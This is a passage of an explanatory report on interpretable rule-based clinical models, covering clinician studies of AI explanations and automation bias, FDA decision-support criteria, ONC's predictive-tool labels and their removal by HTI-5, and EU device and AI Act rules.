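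Other clinicians give similar answers. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a 2025 review, reports that familiar measures such as sensitivity and specificity strongly influence whether clinicians start using an AI tool. In a 2026 survey of acute-care staff, *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% agreed that understanding how an AI produces its results increases trust, but only 47% agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate. The survey shows that most of these clinicians *believe* understanding an AI would make them trust it more. The researchers also take the gap between the two figures as a sign that trust depends on transparency, but the gap can't establish that because the two questions are about different things. Those interviewed also wanted to be able to overrule the AI, and one nurse described going through the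 reasoning again whatever the AI recommended.

### Which explanations they prefer

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, asked 39 nurses and doctors at two American university health systems to compare three kinds of post-hoc explanation. The model was a neural network that uses 55 findings to predict whether a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Each participant saw five artificial patients, all of whom the network rated as high risk, with three explanations for each in random order:

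- An attribution lists the findings that did most to raise or lower the risk, as SHAP does.
- A counterfactual describes which findings would have to change, and how, for the patient to drop out of the top 5% of risk.
- A rule gives conditions that are enough to keep the patient in the top 5%, almost regardless of the other findings. One example combined a breathing rate above 20, a heart rate above 92, extra oxygen and a lactate level above 1.4.

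Participants rated how much they agreed with statements about each explanation, on a scale from −2 to +2. They also ranked the five findings they considered most important and could change the ranking after each explanation.

| | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It increased my trust in the prediction" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "It increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
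| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

(The statements are paraphrases.) Attribution came first on every measure, but its lead was small. When participants rated each kind of explanation again at the end, attribution's leads in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant, and rules scored almost as high for understanding (0.82 against 0.85).

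These results are not evidence against rule-based models. Each rule in this study describes one prediction by a network that nobody can follow, and a doctor can't use it to work out the next patient's risk. In the stroke list, the rules are the model itself. Of the 38 participants who answered, 32 wanted a rule to show only the few most important conditions. That preference is a reason to keep a rule-based model short, but shortening a post-hoc explanation leaves out some of the conditions that the prediction depends on.

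The study also can't measure appropriate reliance. An expert had checked that all five patients looked high-risk, so there were no wrong predictions for participants to catch. An explanation that raises trust is helpful when the prediction is right, but it would be harmful if the prediction were wrong.

### What happens when the model is wrong

In a randomised experiment, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) deliberately gave wrong predictions to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two cases without a model, three with an ordinary model and three with a systematically biased one. About half also saw image explanations showing which parts of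 the X-ray had influenced the model.

Without any model, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model's harm was much larger than the ordinary model's benefit. Explanations seemed to recover 2.3 points of the loss, but the interval ranges from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a useful effect, but even a 7.2-point improvement would not have undone all the harm.

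The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that had learned to predict age, but the researchers presented it as a predictor of pneumonia. Its explanation highlighted the collar bones, chest bones and spine, which are irrelevant to pneumonia, yet some clinicians followed the model and diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion. The US Food and Drug Administration also considers automation bias in its guidance on decision-support software.

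Clinicians can also rely on a model too little. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Five experts had rated 24 drugs for each patient, scoring the best choices 1, fair ones 0.5 and the worst 0. The researchers made up the model's recommendations, with two good ones for every bad one, so a clinician who always followed them would have averaged 0.667.

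| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 0.357 |
| With a good recommendation | 0.384 |
| With a bad recommendation | 0.299 |
| All cases with a recommendation | 0.356 |

Good recommendations made no statistically significant difference to the clinicians' choices, and bad ones made those choices worse. Overall, the clinicians did no better with the model than without it, though following it every time would have almost doubled their score. Their confidence in their choices hardly changed, so they had little sense of when the advice had misled them.

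Some recommendations came with a list of four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the model. Others came with prescribing rules of thumb, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia, which are closer to what a rule-based model would provide. When the recommendation was bad, clinicians scored 0.262 with the list of facts, 0.327 with the rules of thumb and 0.298 with no explanation. These three scores did not differ significantly from one another, so they are not good evidence that the rules of thumb protected clinicians. Only the score with the list of facts was clearly below what clinicians achieved alone.

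Even when a model helps, the explanation may add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced those predictions. The gain from adding the explanation was too small to distinguish from chance.

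Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, looked for every study that had measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust, and found ten. Explanations raised trust in five studies and made no difference in three, and in the other two the effect depended on the explanation. The studies are weak evidence for a general conclusion because all had at least a moderate risk of bias and one had only two participants.

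More trust was not always an improvement. In one of the ten studies, 41 clinicians were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them recognise the wrong ones. In another, some clinicians skipped the explanations because they found them slow, complicated or redundant, while others used them only to confirm what they already thought. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that none of the ten studies tried to establish how much trust would be appropriate.

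Developers rarely check whether clinicians benefit from the explanations they provide. Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 169 studies of AI for kidney disease in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*. Sixteen used either a post-hoc explanation method such as SHAP or a model that people could interpret directly. None thoroughly tested with clinicians whether the explanations were accurate, understandable and useful. Two other studies compared their models with clinicians' judgement, but neither used post-hoc explanations or a directly interpretable model.

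### Experiments with a readable model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested a readable model instead of explanations of a black box. In four experiments, 3,800 lay people recruited online estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a weighted sum like the nausea formula. The formula used two facts about the flat for some participants and eight for others. Within each group, some saw the weights and others saw only the result. For ordinary flats, all four versions gave the same prediction, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

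In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each flat, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-fact formula with its weights guessed its predictions best, so it was readable in practice. They were also slightly more confident that it was right than people who saw the eight-fact version whose workings were hidden, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed it no more closely. On average, people would have been more accurate if they had simply accepted the model's predictions. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, again found no difference in how closely people followed the model, and no clear difference in confidence.

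The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom and does not adjust for this unusual combination, so its prediction was much too high. In both experiments, people who could see the weights corrected the prediction less than people who could not, although seeing the weights should have made the error easier to notice.

The third experiment had a different result. Participants estimated every price before they knew there would be a model, and then had a chance to revise their estimates. This allowed the researchers to measure weight of advice:

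weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the visible two-fact formula as for the hidden eight-fact one. This time, people who saw the formula's coefficients were no worse at correcting the prediction for the unusual flat.

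Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the flat, and that estimating the price first had made them look at it properly. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, participants who got no warning corrected the model less if they saw the weights. Those who were warned corrected it more, and seeing the weights made no significant difference to how much they corrected it.

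This weakens one of the arguments for short rules, that doctors can see when a rule may not suit a patient. A doctor who can see that the ankle rule relies on tenderness, for example, is supposed to realise that it may fail for a patient with numb feet. Participants in the fourth experiment could see everything they needed to correct the model, which had only two weights, and the number of bedrooms was on the same screen. But many apparently did not make the connection until somebody pointed out that the flat was unusual.

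Some clinicians want warnings of this kind. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026) asked future users of a system that recommends ventilator settings to choose among 17 kinds of explanation. For the main screen, they chose a warning about unusual patient values and a measure of the system's certainty. Rules that approximate the system's reasoning went on a second screen, along with two other kinds of explanation. When four doctors and four nurses tried a mock-up, the doctors found the second screen useful, but the nurses thought it was too detailed.

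### A scoring system against an AI

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) compared a real clinical score with a black box. The score, Modified Centor, estimates the chance of strep throat from the patient's age and four signs and symptoms, such as fever and the absence of a cough. In the study, 121 clinicians who treat patients remotely each read four cases with the score, then four others with an AI that appeared to diagnose strep from a photograph of the throat and came with one of three kinds of supporting information.

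The clinicians made more accurate diagnoses with the AI than with the score and agreed with the AI more often, but they reported trusting the score more. With the AI, they were also more likely to order a confirmatory test for patients without strep.

However, the accuracy comparison was unfair to the score. The researchers wrote the AI's answers, and all of them were correct. For the patients who had strep, the score gave a risk of 11% to 17%. A doctor who relied on that estimate would conclude that the patient probably did not have strep, but the researchers counted this as disagreeing with the score and as a wrong diagnosis. Doctors normally use the score to decide whom to test, and a 17% risk may well justify a test. The cases with the score also always came first, which could have affected the results.

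The clinicians' greater trust in the score is also hard to interpret. They may have trusted it because they could follow it, or because it is an established score that many of them presumably knew already. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare it with an equally familiar black box or with an unfamiliar score.

### From explanations to rules

Most of the experiments with clinicians tested post-hoc explanations, and only some of their findings are likely to hold for readable models. Rudin's objection that an explanation can misrepresent its model does not apply to a rule list. But clinicians accepted the prediction of the model that had learned to predict age even though its explanation correctly pointed to the bones. The experiments with flats suggest that a readable model would not necessarily prevent that kind of mistake.

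A written rule might still make the mistake easier to notice. Someone looking at highlighted bones has to work out that the model is using them to judge age, whereas "if the patient is over 80, diagnose pneumonia" needs no interpretation. Doctors also know far more about pneumonia than most online participants know about New York property. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warn that their results might not hold for experts, for medicine or for rule lists. A better test would give clinicians the same predictions, some of them wrong, and present the model as a black box, a black box with an explanation, or a short list of rules.

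How a doctor applies a rule may matter as much as whether she can read it. With the ankle rule, she has to examine the patient before she gets an answer, which is a little like estimating the price of a flat before seeing the model's prediction. Some of the clinicians Khan and colleagues interviewed wanted software to fill in the VOCAL-Penn score's laboratory values automatically. That would save time and prevent typing errors, but it could also take away a chance for the doctor to notice that a patient is unusual.

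These experiments studied people using a model rather than checking it before use. The people who found the asthma rule were doing such a check, with time to look for faults and no particular patient to decide about. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did the same on a small scale in the experiments with flats. They came up with the three-bathroom flat by reading their own formula and seeing that it would value extra bathrooms far too highly. They point out that such a weakness would have been harder to find in a black box.

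## What do regulators require, and does readable logic satisfy it?

In the United States, some decision-support software can reach clinicians without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. One condition is that clinicians can check the basis of its recommendations for themselves. Readable logic does not guarantee that software meets this condition, although the condition seems to suit rule-based models. Even a five-line rule can fail it, and a model that nobody can follow might meet it.

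### The four criteria for Non-Device CDS

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The FDA calls exempt software Non-Device CDS, where CDS stands for clinical decision support, and explains how it interprets the law in a guidance document, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
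2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

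All four criteria concern what the developer intends the software to do. The fourth doesn't require anyone to check whether clinicians review the basis of a recommendation.

The FDA published the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. Its commissioner presented it as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. The law firm Covington (2026) does not see a fundamental shift, because the FDA kept many of its existing policies. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the fourth criterion in other ways. They also judge for themselves whether their software is exempt, since there is no certificate to apply for.

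The first two criteria are about what goes into the software. A radiologist's written finding, a single blood pressure reading and a potassium result all count as medical information. A scan does not, and neither does the pattern produced by a continuous glucose monitor. Rule-based models mostly use listed findings, so they usually meet both criteria. A black box's output can also count as medical information. The FDA gives the example of a summary stating that image-reading software made twelve annotations on a scan, provided that the software is legally on the market. A rule with the condition "more than ten annotations" could therefore meet both criteria, even though the doctor could follow the rule but not how the software made the annotations.

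Repeated measurements are harder to classify, and the FDA acknowledges a continuum between a single sample and continuous sampling. It exempts software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests intravenous fluids, if the software also meets the fourth criterion. But it considers software to be analysing a pattern if it estimates the size of a heart attack from several troponin tests over 24 hours, or looks for signs of deterioration in hourly heart rates and oxygen levels.

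The five Dutch rules for predicting a return to intensive care probably fail the first criterion, because one of them uses a patient's median breathing rate over the last 24 hours, which summarizes repeated measurements. A clinician can read "median breathing rate at least 23.5" as easily as any other condition, but the criterion concerns the type of input, not how easy it is to understand.

Under the third criterion, software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers also counts as a device, although the FDA chooses not to regulate some of this software under other policies. A developer who put the nausea score in an app for patients could not use this exemption, even though patients could easily add up the score themselves.

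### What the clinician has to be able to review

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling include:

- **Purpose.** What the software is for, which professionals should use it, and for which patients.
- **Inputs.** What information it needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant, and how good the data must be.
- **Development and validation.** A plain-language account of the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. A clinician should be able to judge whether those data resemble their own patients, and for which groups the software is untested or unreliable.
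- **The patient at hand.** Relevant facts about this patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

The FDA's recommendations apply to both simple and complex software, even if its workings are a trade secret. The FDA lists machine learning, expert panels and statistical models among the methods a developer might describe, so it does not explicitly require an interpretable model. But it does say that seeing how the logic was applied to the patient will help a clinician understand the software's recommendation, and a rule-based model has a clear advantage there.

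The seven-line stroke list shows how far that advantage goes. If a developer turned it into software, the doctor could see which line matched the patient and why. But she would still need to know some things that aren't in the list. It is for people with atrial fibrillation, "cerebrovascular disorder" means a code in an insurance claim, and the researchers developed and tested it only on Medicaid patients.

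Missing information is a more serious problem. Suppose a 68-year-old had a mini-stroke five years ago, but the record is at another hospital. Line 3 should apply, giving a risk of 23.8%. Without the record, line 6 applies instead, giving 4.6%. The doctor can follow every step without noticing the mistake, because the list treats "no record of a mini-stroke" as "no mini-stroke". A software warning that the history was incomplete would help her more than rereading the rule.

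### Kidney failure, mammograms and sepsis

The FDA illustrates the criteria with dozens of examples. One program it considers exempt takes a patient's diagnosis of end-stage kidney disease, test results and demographic details, and lists treatment options from clinical guidelines. The program identifies its inputs and the guidelines it uses, and describes how the patient's information matches the criteria for each option. It also flags any expected information missing from the record. The decision is not urgent, so a kidney specialist has time to review all this.

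A program that applies a clinical guideline is close to a rule-based model in the everyday sense. The guideline might recommend an option if certain conditions hold, and the program shows the doctor which of them hold for her patient. These rules come from guidelines supported by published evidence. A rule that an algorithm found in hospital records last month would be just as readable, but its developer would have to supply the evidence.

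In an example that the FDA considers a device, a program uses a patient's medical record, including her latest mammogram report, to list options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The labelling covers its purpose, users, patients and outputs, and the decision is not urgent. It fails the fourth criterion for three reasons:

- It does not adequately disclose which facts it takes from the record or the radiologist's report.
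- The clinician cannot tell whether the developer kept the training and validation data separate, or how the cases were spread across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups.
- The program gives no information about the key variables behind its recommendations.

A readable model would solve the third problem and most of the first, but none of the second, because a rule list learned from 100,000 cases contains no information about whose cases they were. The FDA bases its verdict on the three problems "taken together", so the example doesn't show whether any one of them alone would make the program a device.

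Developers of black boxes might argue that a post-hoc explanation solves the third problem, since SHAP provides a list of key variables. The FDA does not rule on this in the guidance, and its wording allows the argument. Rudin would object that such a list lets the clinician review only a summary of the reasoning. That objection is strong if "the basis" of a recommendation means the calculation that produced it, but the FDA seems to mean something broader that includes the data and the studies.

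Two other examples support the broader reading. In both, software ranks approved drugs for a patient by comparing the patient's diagnosis and demographic details with outcomes in a database of clinical studies. The first program, which ranks chemotherapy drugs, gives clinicians the full study reports, summarises how strong each study is, and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The second, which ranks treatments for depression, does not provide the full reports or identify the closest matches, and it omits the warnings from the drugs' labels. The FDA treats the first as exempt and the second as a device, although both could use the same ranking method.

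In the FDA's sepsis example, a program analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis or stroke, and alerts a clinician. It is a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output or directive and supports a time-critical decision. The FDA does not say how the program reaches its conclusion, so a readable rule with only three conditions would presumably be a device too.

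Another of the examples is a scoring algorithm for suspected stroke. A radiologist scores differences between regions of the brain on the patient's scan, and the algorithm uses this to indicate whether the doctor should start a particular drug. This program is also a device because it gives a specific directive about an urgent treatment, even though its input is a human finding and its method may be simple arithmetic.

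The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, which makes automation bias more likely. A doctor can check a short rule's four conditions in seconds, and advocates could argue for an exception on that basis, but checking the evidence for the rule or whether it suits an unusual patient takes longer. People who could see a two-weight formula for flat prices still often failed to correct its estimate for a flat with three bathrooms. So the FDA has a reasonable case for treating urgent rules alike, though its argument about time is weaker for a short rule than for a long report.

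### Software that gives a single answer

The third criterion used to be a particular problem for scoring systems. The FDA interprets "recommendations" as options that a clinician can weigh, so software fails the criterion if it gives a specific diagnosis or tells the doctor what to do. In its 2022 guidance, the agency treated a risk score for a specific disease as this kind of output, so a scoring system could count as a device even if its developer showed every point in the calculation.

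The 2026 guidance relaxes this. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules for devices. This policy, called enforcement discretion, is weaker than the exemption because the software is still legally a device and the FDA could change the policy without a new law from Congress.

The FDA contrasts software that it would leave alone with similar software that it would regulate:

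| Left alone | Regulated |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart and circulation problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the same problems within the next 24 hours, or also uses genetic variants with no established relevance |
| Assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a care pathway | Does this for acute back pain after an injury or in another emergency |
| Estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care |
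| Recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |

Like the first example on the left, the stroke list uses facts in the patient's record to predict a circulatory problem over the course of a year. A developer with suitable documentation could reasonably expect the FDA not to intervene. The nausea score probably belongs on the left too.

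MYCIN, the 1970s program that recommended antibiotics, is harder to classify. It resembles the last example on the left, and doctors could read its rules. But several of its test cases were patients with meningitis, which can kill within hours, so the FDA would probably regulate a modern version used for meningitis.

The FDA's guidance counts a prediction about the next 24 hours as time-critical and one about the next 90 days as not, but gives no cut-off between them. The Dutch rules predict a return to intensive care within seven days, and staff would use them to decide whether a patient can leave today. The FDA would regulate a program that uses daily readings of heart rate and oxygen to predict whether a heart-failure patient will need to go into hospital, and it considers that prediction time-critical. That suggests it might regulate the Dutch rules as well, even if the breathing rate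 weren't a problem.

The ankle rule gives one answer, whether to order an X-ray. A doctor who applies it from memory is not using software, so the FDA's software requirements do not apply. An app that applies it for her might fall under the FDA's enforcement discretion, since an ankle fracture is rarely an emergency, but none of the agency's examples is similar enough to be sure.

An exempt rule can still be unsafe. Suppose a developer in the 1990s had sold a list that included the asthma rule, for use in decisions that were not urgent. Every condition in the list would have been visible, and the developer could have described a large set of patients from many hospitals and reported good results on separate test patients. The list could have met the fourth criterion in full, and the only safeguard would have been a doctor who read the asthma rule and objected.

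### What device review asks for

Software that fails the four criteria can still be sold, but its developer usually needs the FDA's permission first. The most common route is called 510(k), in which the developer has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, meaning about as safe and effective. For a new kind of product with low or moderate risk, the developer can ask the FDA to create a new category. The riskiest products need direct evidence that they are safe and effective.

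None of these routes requires logic that a clinician can follow. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,450 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, including 295 cleared that year. Many read medical images, a task for which no short rule exists.

American law therefore gives developers some choice over who checks their software. The clinician is supposed to check each recommendation if the software is exempt, while the FDA checks the product before sale if it is a device. A black box for reading scans must go through the FDA, but a rule-based model for unhurried decisions can often qualify for the exemption. Developers have a practical reason to prefer readable models, since the exemption saves them the cost and delay of a review.

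FDA clearance is not evidence that using a device improves care, because a developer can usually obtain it without testing that. According to The Regulatory Review, fewer than 2% of the cleared AI devices had support from randomised trials. A 2025 analysis that it cites found that most public summaries for 510(k) devices lacked details of the study design, the number of patients or their demographic make-up. The FDA may have seen these details, but without them a hospital cannot judge whether a device would work for its own patients.

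### Labels for predictive tools

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), another part of the American government, tried to get information about models to hospitals whether or not the FDA regulated those models. ONC certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. ONC's HTI-1 rule, finalised in late 2023, required certified software to provide 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool supplied with it. People often compared this set of attributes to a nutrition label or called it a model card.

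According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the requirement took effect in January 2025 and covered tools such as sepsis alerts and readmission scores. The attributes included who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, its performance, and how its developer would maintain it. Developers also had to manage their tools' risks. The Regulatory Review lists validity, fairness, safety and intelligibility among the qualities they had to consider.

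HTI-1 defined a predictive tool as one whose model derives relationships from training data, however simple or complex the model is. A neural network needed a label, and so did a score with four whole-number points if an algorithm had learned the points from patient records. Rules that experts had written from a guideline did not count as predictive and had a shorter list of required attributes.

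A label did not have to contain the model's logic. The developer of a black box could comply by filling in all 31 attributes, while the developer of a readable rule could break the requirement by leaving out its validation results. HTI-1 was mainly about whether a model is accurate for the patients at hand, which is a different matter from whether anyone can read it. The FDA's recommendations for exempt software overlap with it but put more emphasis on the individual patient:

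| Information | ONC's label | FDA's advice for exempt software |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and patients | Yes | Yes |
| Data behind the model | Yes | Yes |
| Results of validation | Yes | Yes |
| Who paid for the tool | Yes | No |
| Plans for maintenance and updates | Yes | No |
| Missing or unexpected values for this patient | No | Yes |
| How the logic applied to this patient | No | Yes |

### The end of the labels

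ONC has now abolished the requirement. It released its final HTI-5 rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 26 October 2026 and officially published it two days later. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule removes both the labels and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

Most of HTI-5 takes effect 60 days after publication, and a few parts follow on 1 January 2027. The sixtieth day is Sunday 27 December, and Nonalgorithmic lists Monday 28 December as the date of the change for predictive tools. The requirement formally remains in force until then.

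ONC originally planned to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven, according to *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, its summary of the proposed rule. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule removes only 14 and revises seven. ONC kept the planned removal that affects the labels.

When ONC proposed this, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to the law firm Reed Smith. In the final rule, according to Nonalgorithmic, ONC reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the labels while caring for patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

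ONC puts the savings from HTI-5 at $1.55 billion. Pennic explains that this is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever, with future savings discounted by 7% a year. The figure covers all the criteria that the rule removes or revises, so it can't be used to judge whether the labels alone were worth their cost.

Most of the people who commented on the labels opposed removing them. Some argued that bedside clinicians were never the main readers. Michael Craige, the head of Precoh, made the same case in The Regulatory Review before ONC finalised the rule. He wrote that hospitals' purchasing officers, compliance staff and quality committees needed the information in a standard form to compare products and audit those they had bought. Without the labels, each hospital has to ask for the information itself, for every tool. Craige wanted to keep the attributes and make them machine-readable,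 so that hospitals could check them continuously.

This objection is a good answer to ONC's first reason. A committee may need to read a label only once before a thousand clinicians use the tool, so the number of clinicians who open it is a poor measure of its value. The objection also fits the history of the asthma rule, which people found by checking a model in advance. It would be stronger with evidence of hospitals rejecting or correcting a tool because of its label. Neither article provides any, though the labels had existed for less than two years.

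The FDA's fourth criterion depends on clinicians being able to review the basis of a recommendation, but much of what the FDA recommends showing them is the same material that ONC says they rarely read. If ONC is right, a developer can satisfy the criterion with information that almost nobody opens. A short rule shown next to its result may do better than a separate document because the doctor sees it without having to look for it, but that doesn't prove more doctors would read it.

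ONC's third reason has a gap, because Non-Device CDS is by definition software that the FDA does not review. Nonalgorithmic concludes that the rule against discrimination is the only federal protection left for such tools. That is slightly overstated, because a developer who stops disclosing how it validated a tool may lose the exemption and have to go through device review. But the FDA's recommendations are not binding, and no agency routinely checks whether developers of exempt software have followed them.

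Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic advises them to request all 31 attributes when they buy a tool and again whenever the developer updates it, to monitor its performance themselves, and to record how often staff overrule it. The article illustrates why such records matter with a Medicare trial of AI for approving treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the figure to 84%. The reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not.

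A hospital with a rule-based model needs somewhat less information from the developer, since it can read the inputs and cut-offs directly. It still depends on the developer to disclose the source of the data, the results of any tests and the plans for updates.

### The rule against discrimination

ONC relied on section 92.210 of the federal health regulations, which the Department of Health and Human Services adopted in 2024. The rule applies to hospitals, insurers and other health organisations that receive federal money, but not to the companies that sell them software. Covered organisations must not discriminate through the tools they use to support decisions about patients. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

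The definition of a tool covers both automated and non-automated methods, and there is no exemption for tools whose logic clinicians can read. The definition therefore includes a printed scoring system on the wall of an emergency department, even though that system is not software and the FDA's criteria do not apply to it.

Readable models make the first duty easy. A reader can see that the nausea score counts being a woman and that the stroke list uses age. Neither is forbidden, since the hospital must reduce the risk of discrimination but need not remove every such input. With a black box, the hospital must rely on the developer for a list of inputs, and the labels were one source of that information. HTI-5 removes the developer's duty to provide it, although hospitals must still find out which inputs a model uses.

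Reading a rule helps less with the second duty. A rule that doesn't mention race can still work badly for one group, for example because patients in that group had fewer tests and so have fewer diagnoses on record. Someone has to measure the rule's errors separately in each group to discover this.

### The European Union

European law has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose basis a clinician can review. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally at least a class IIa device, and the class rises with the harm that a wrong decision could cause. An independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess such software before sale. Readable logic does not lower the class, so a program that is exempt in the United States may need a full assessment in Europe.

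The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties, but only for AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. According to its introductory recitals, the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". An app that checks the conditions of a guideline written by a committee would probably fall outside the Act, although it could still be a medical device.

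Some systems built from human rules still count as AI, however. The recitals include systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge, and the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example. MYCIN would probably count, because it chained its rules together to reach conclusions that nobody had written down for the particular patient.

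Rules learned from data are more likely to count as AI systems. An algorithm found the conditions in the stroke list, so people did not define its rules alone, even though the list is short enough to print on a card. The ankle rule is a borderline case because researchers used recursive partitioning to help choose its conditions but also revised it themselves, and an app that applies the rule only checks those conditions. It is unclear whether scoring systems count, because the Commission's guidelines also exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression in a passage that is hard to interpret.

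An AI system that is a medical device is "high-risk" under the Act if a notified body has to assess it. Two articles then bear directly on readability:

- **Article 13** requires the system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must cover matters such as its purpose, accuracy and known risks, and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups.
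- **Article 14** requires human oversight. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the system.

Neither article requires an interpretable model. Article 13 is about interpreting the output, which a doctor might do with a well-calibrated risk estimate and good instructions even if she could not follow the calculation. Article 14 refers to the "interpretation tools and methods available", which seems to allow post-hoc explanations. A rule list makes both duties easier to meet, but its developer would still have to document its accuracy.

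Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but it covers only part of medicine. It applies to high-risk systems on a separate list of sensitive uses, which includes triaging emergency patients and deciding who is eligible for public health care services, but not medical devices in general. The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

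A patient given the lowest priority by an emergency department might therefore have a right to an explanation, while one whose cancer treatment depended on a risk model might not. Even the emergency patient has no right to see the model itself. A hospital that used a scoring system could give her the points, but one that used a black box could describe only the AI's role and the doctor's reasons, not how the AI had reached its result.

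The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the list of sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

In December 2025, the Commission proposed a revision of the Medical Device Regulation that would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act under which Articles 13 and 14 do not apply to them directly. The Commission could then add similar requirements through device law. The revision would also put some decision-support software in lower risk classes, based on the harm it could cause and not on whether clinicians can read its logic.

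## How is a rule tested before it is relied on?

American and European regulators both ask developers how they validated a model, meaning how they compared its predictions with what happened to real patients. A developer might have spent an afternoon testing the model on the records used to build it, or five years testing it in other hospitals. Both count as validation, but only the second shows how well the model predicts outcomes for patients elsewhere.

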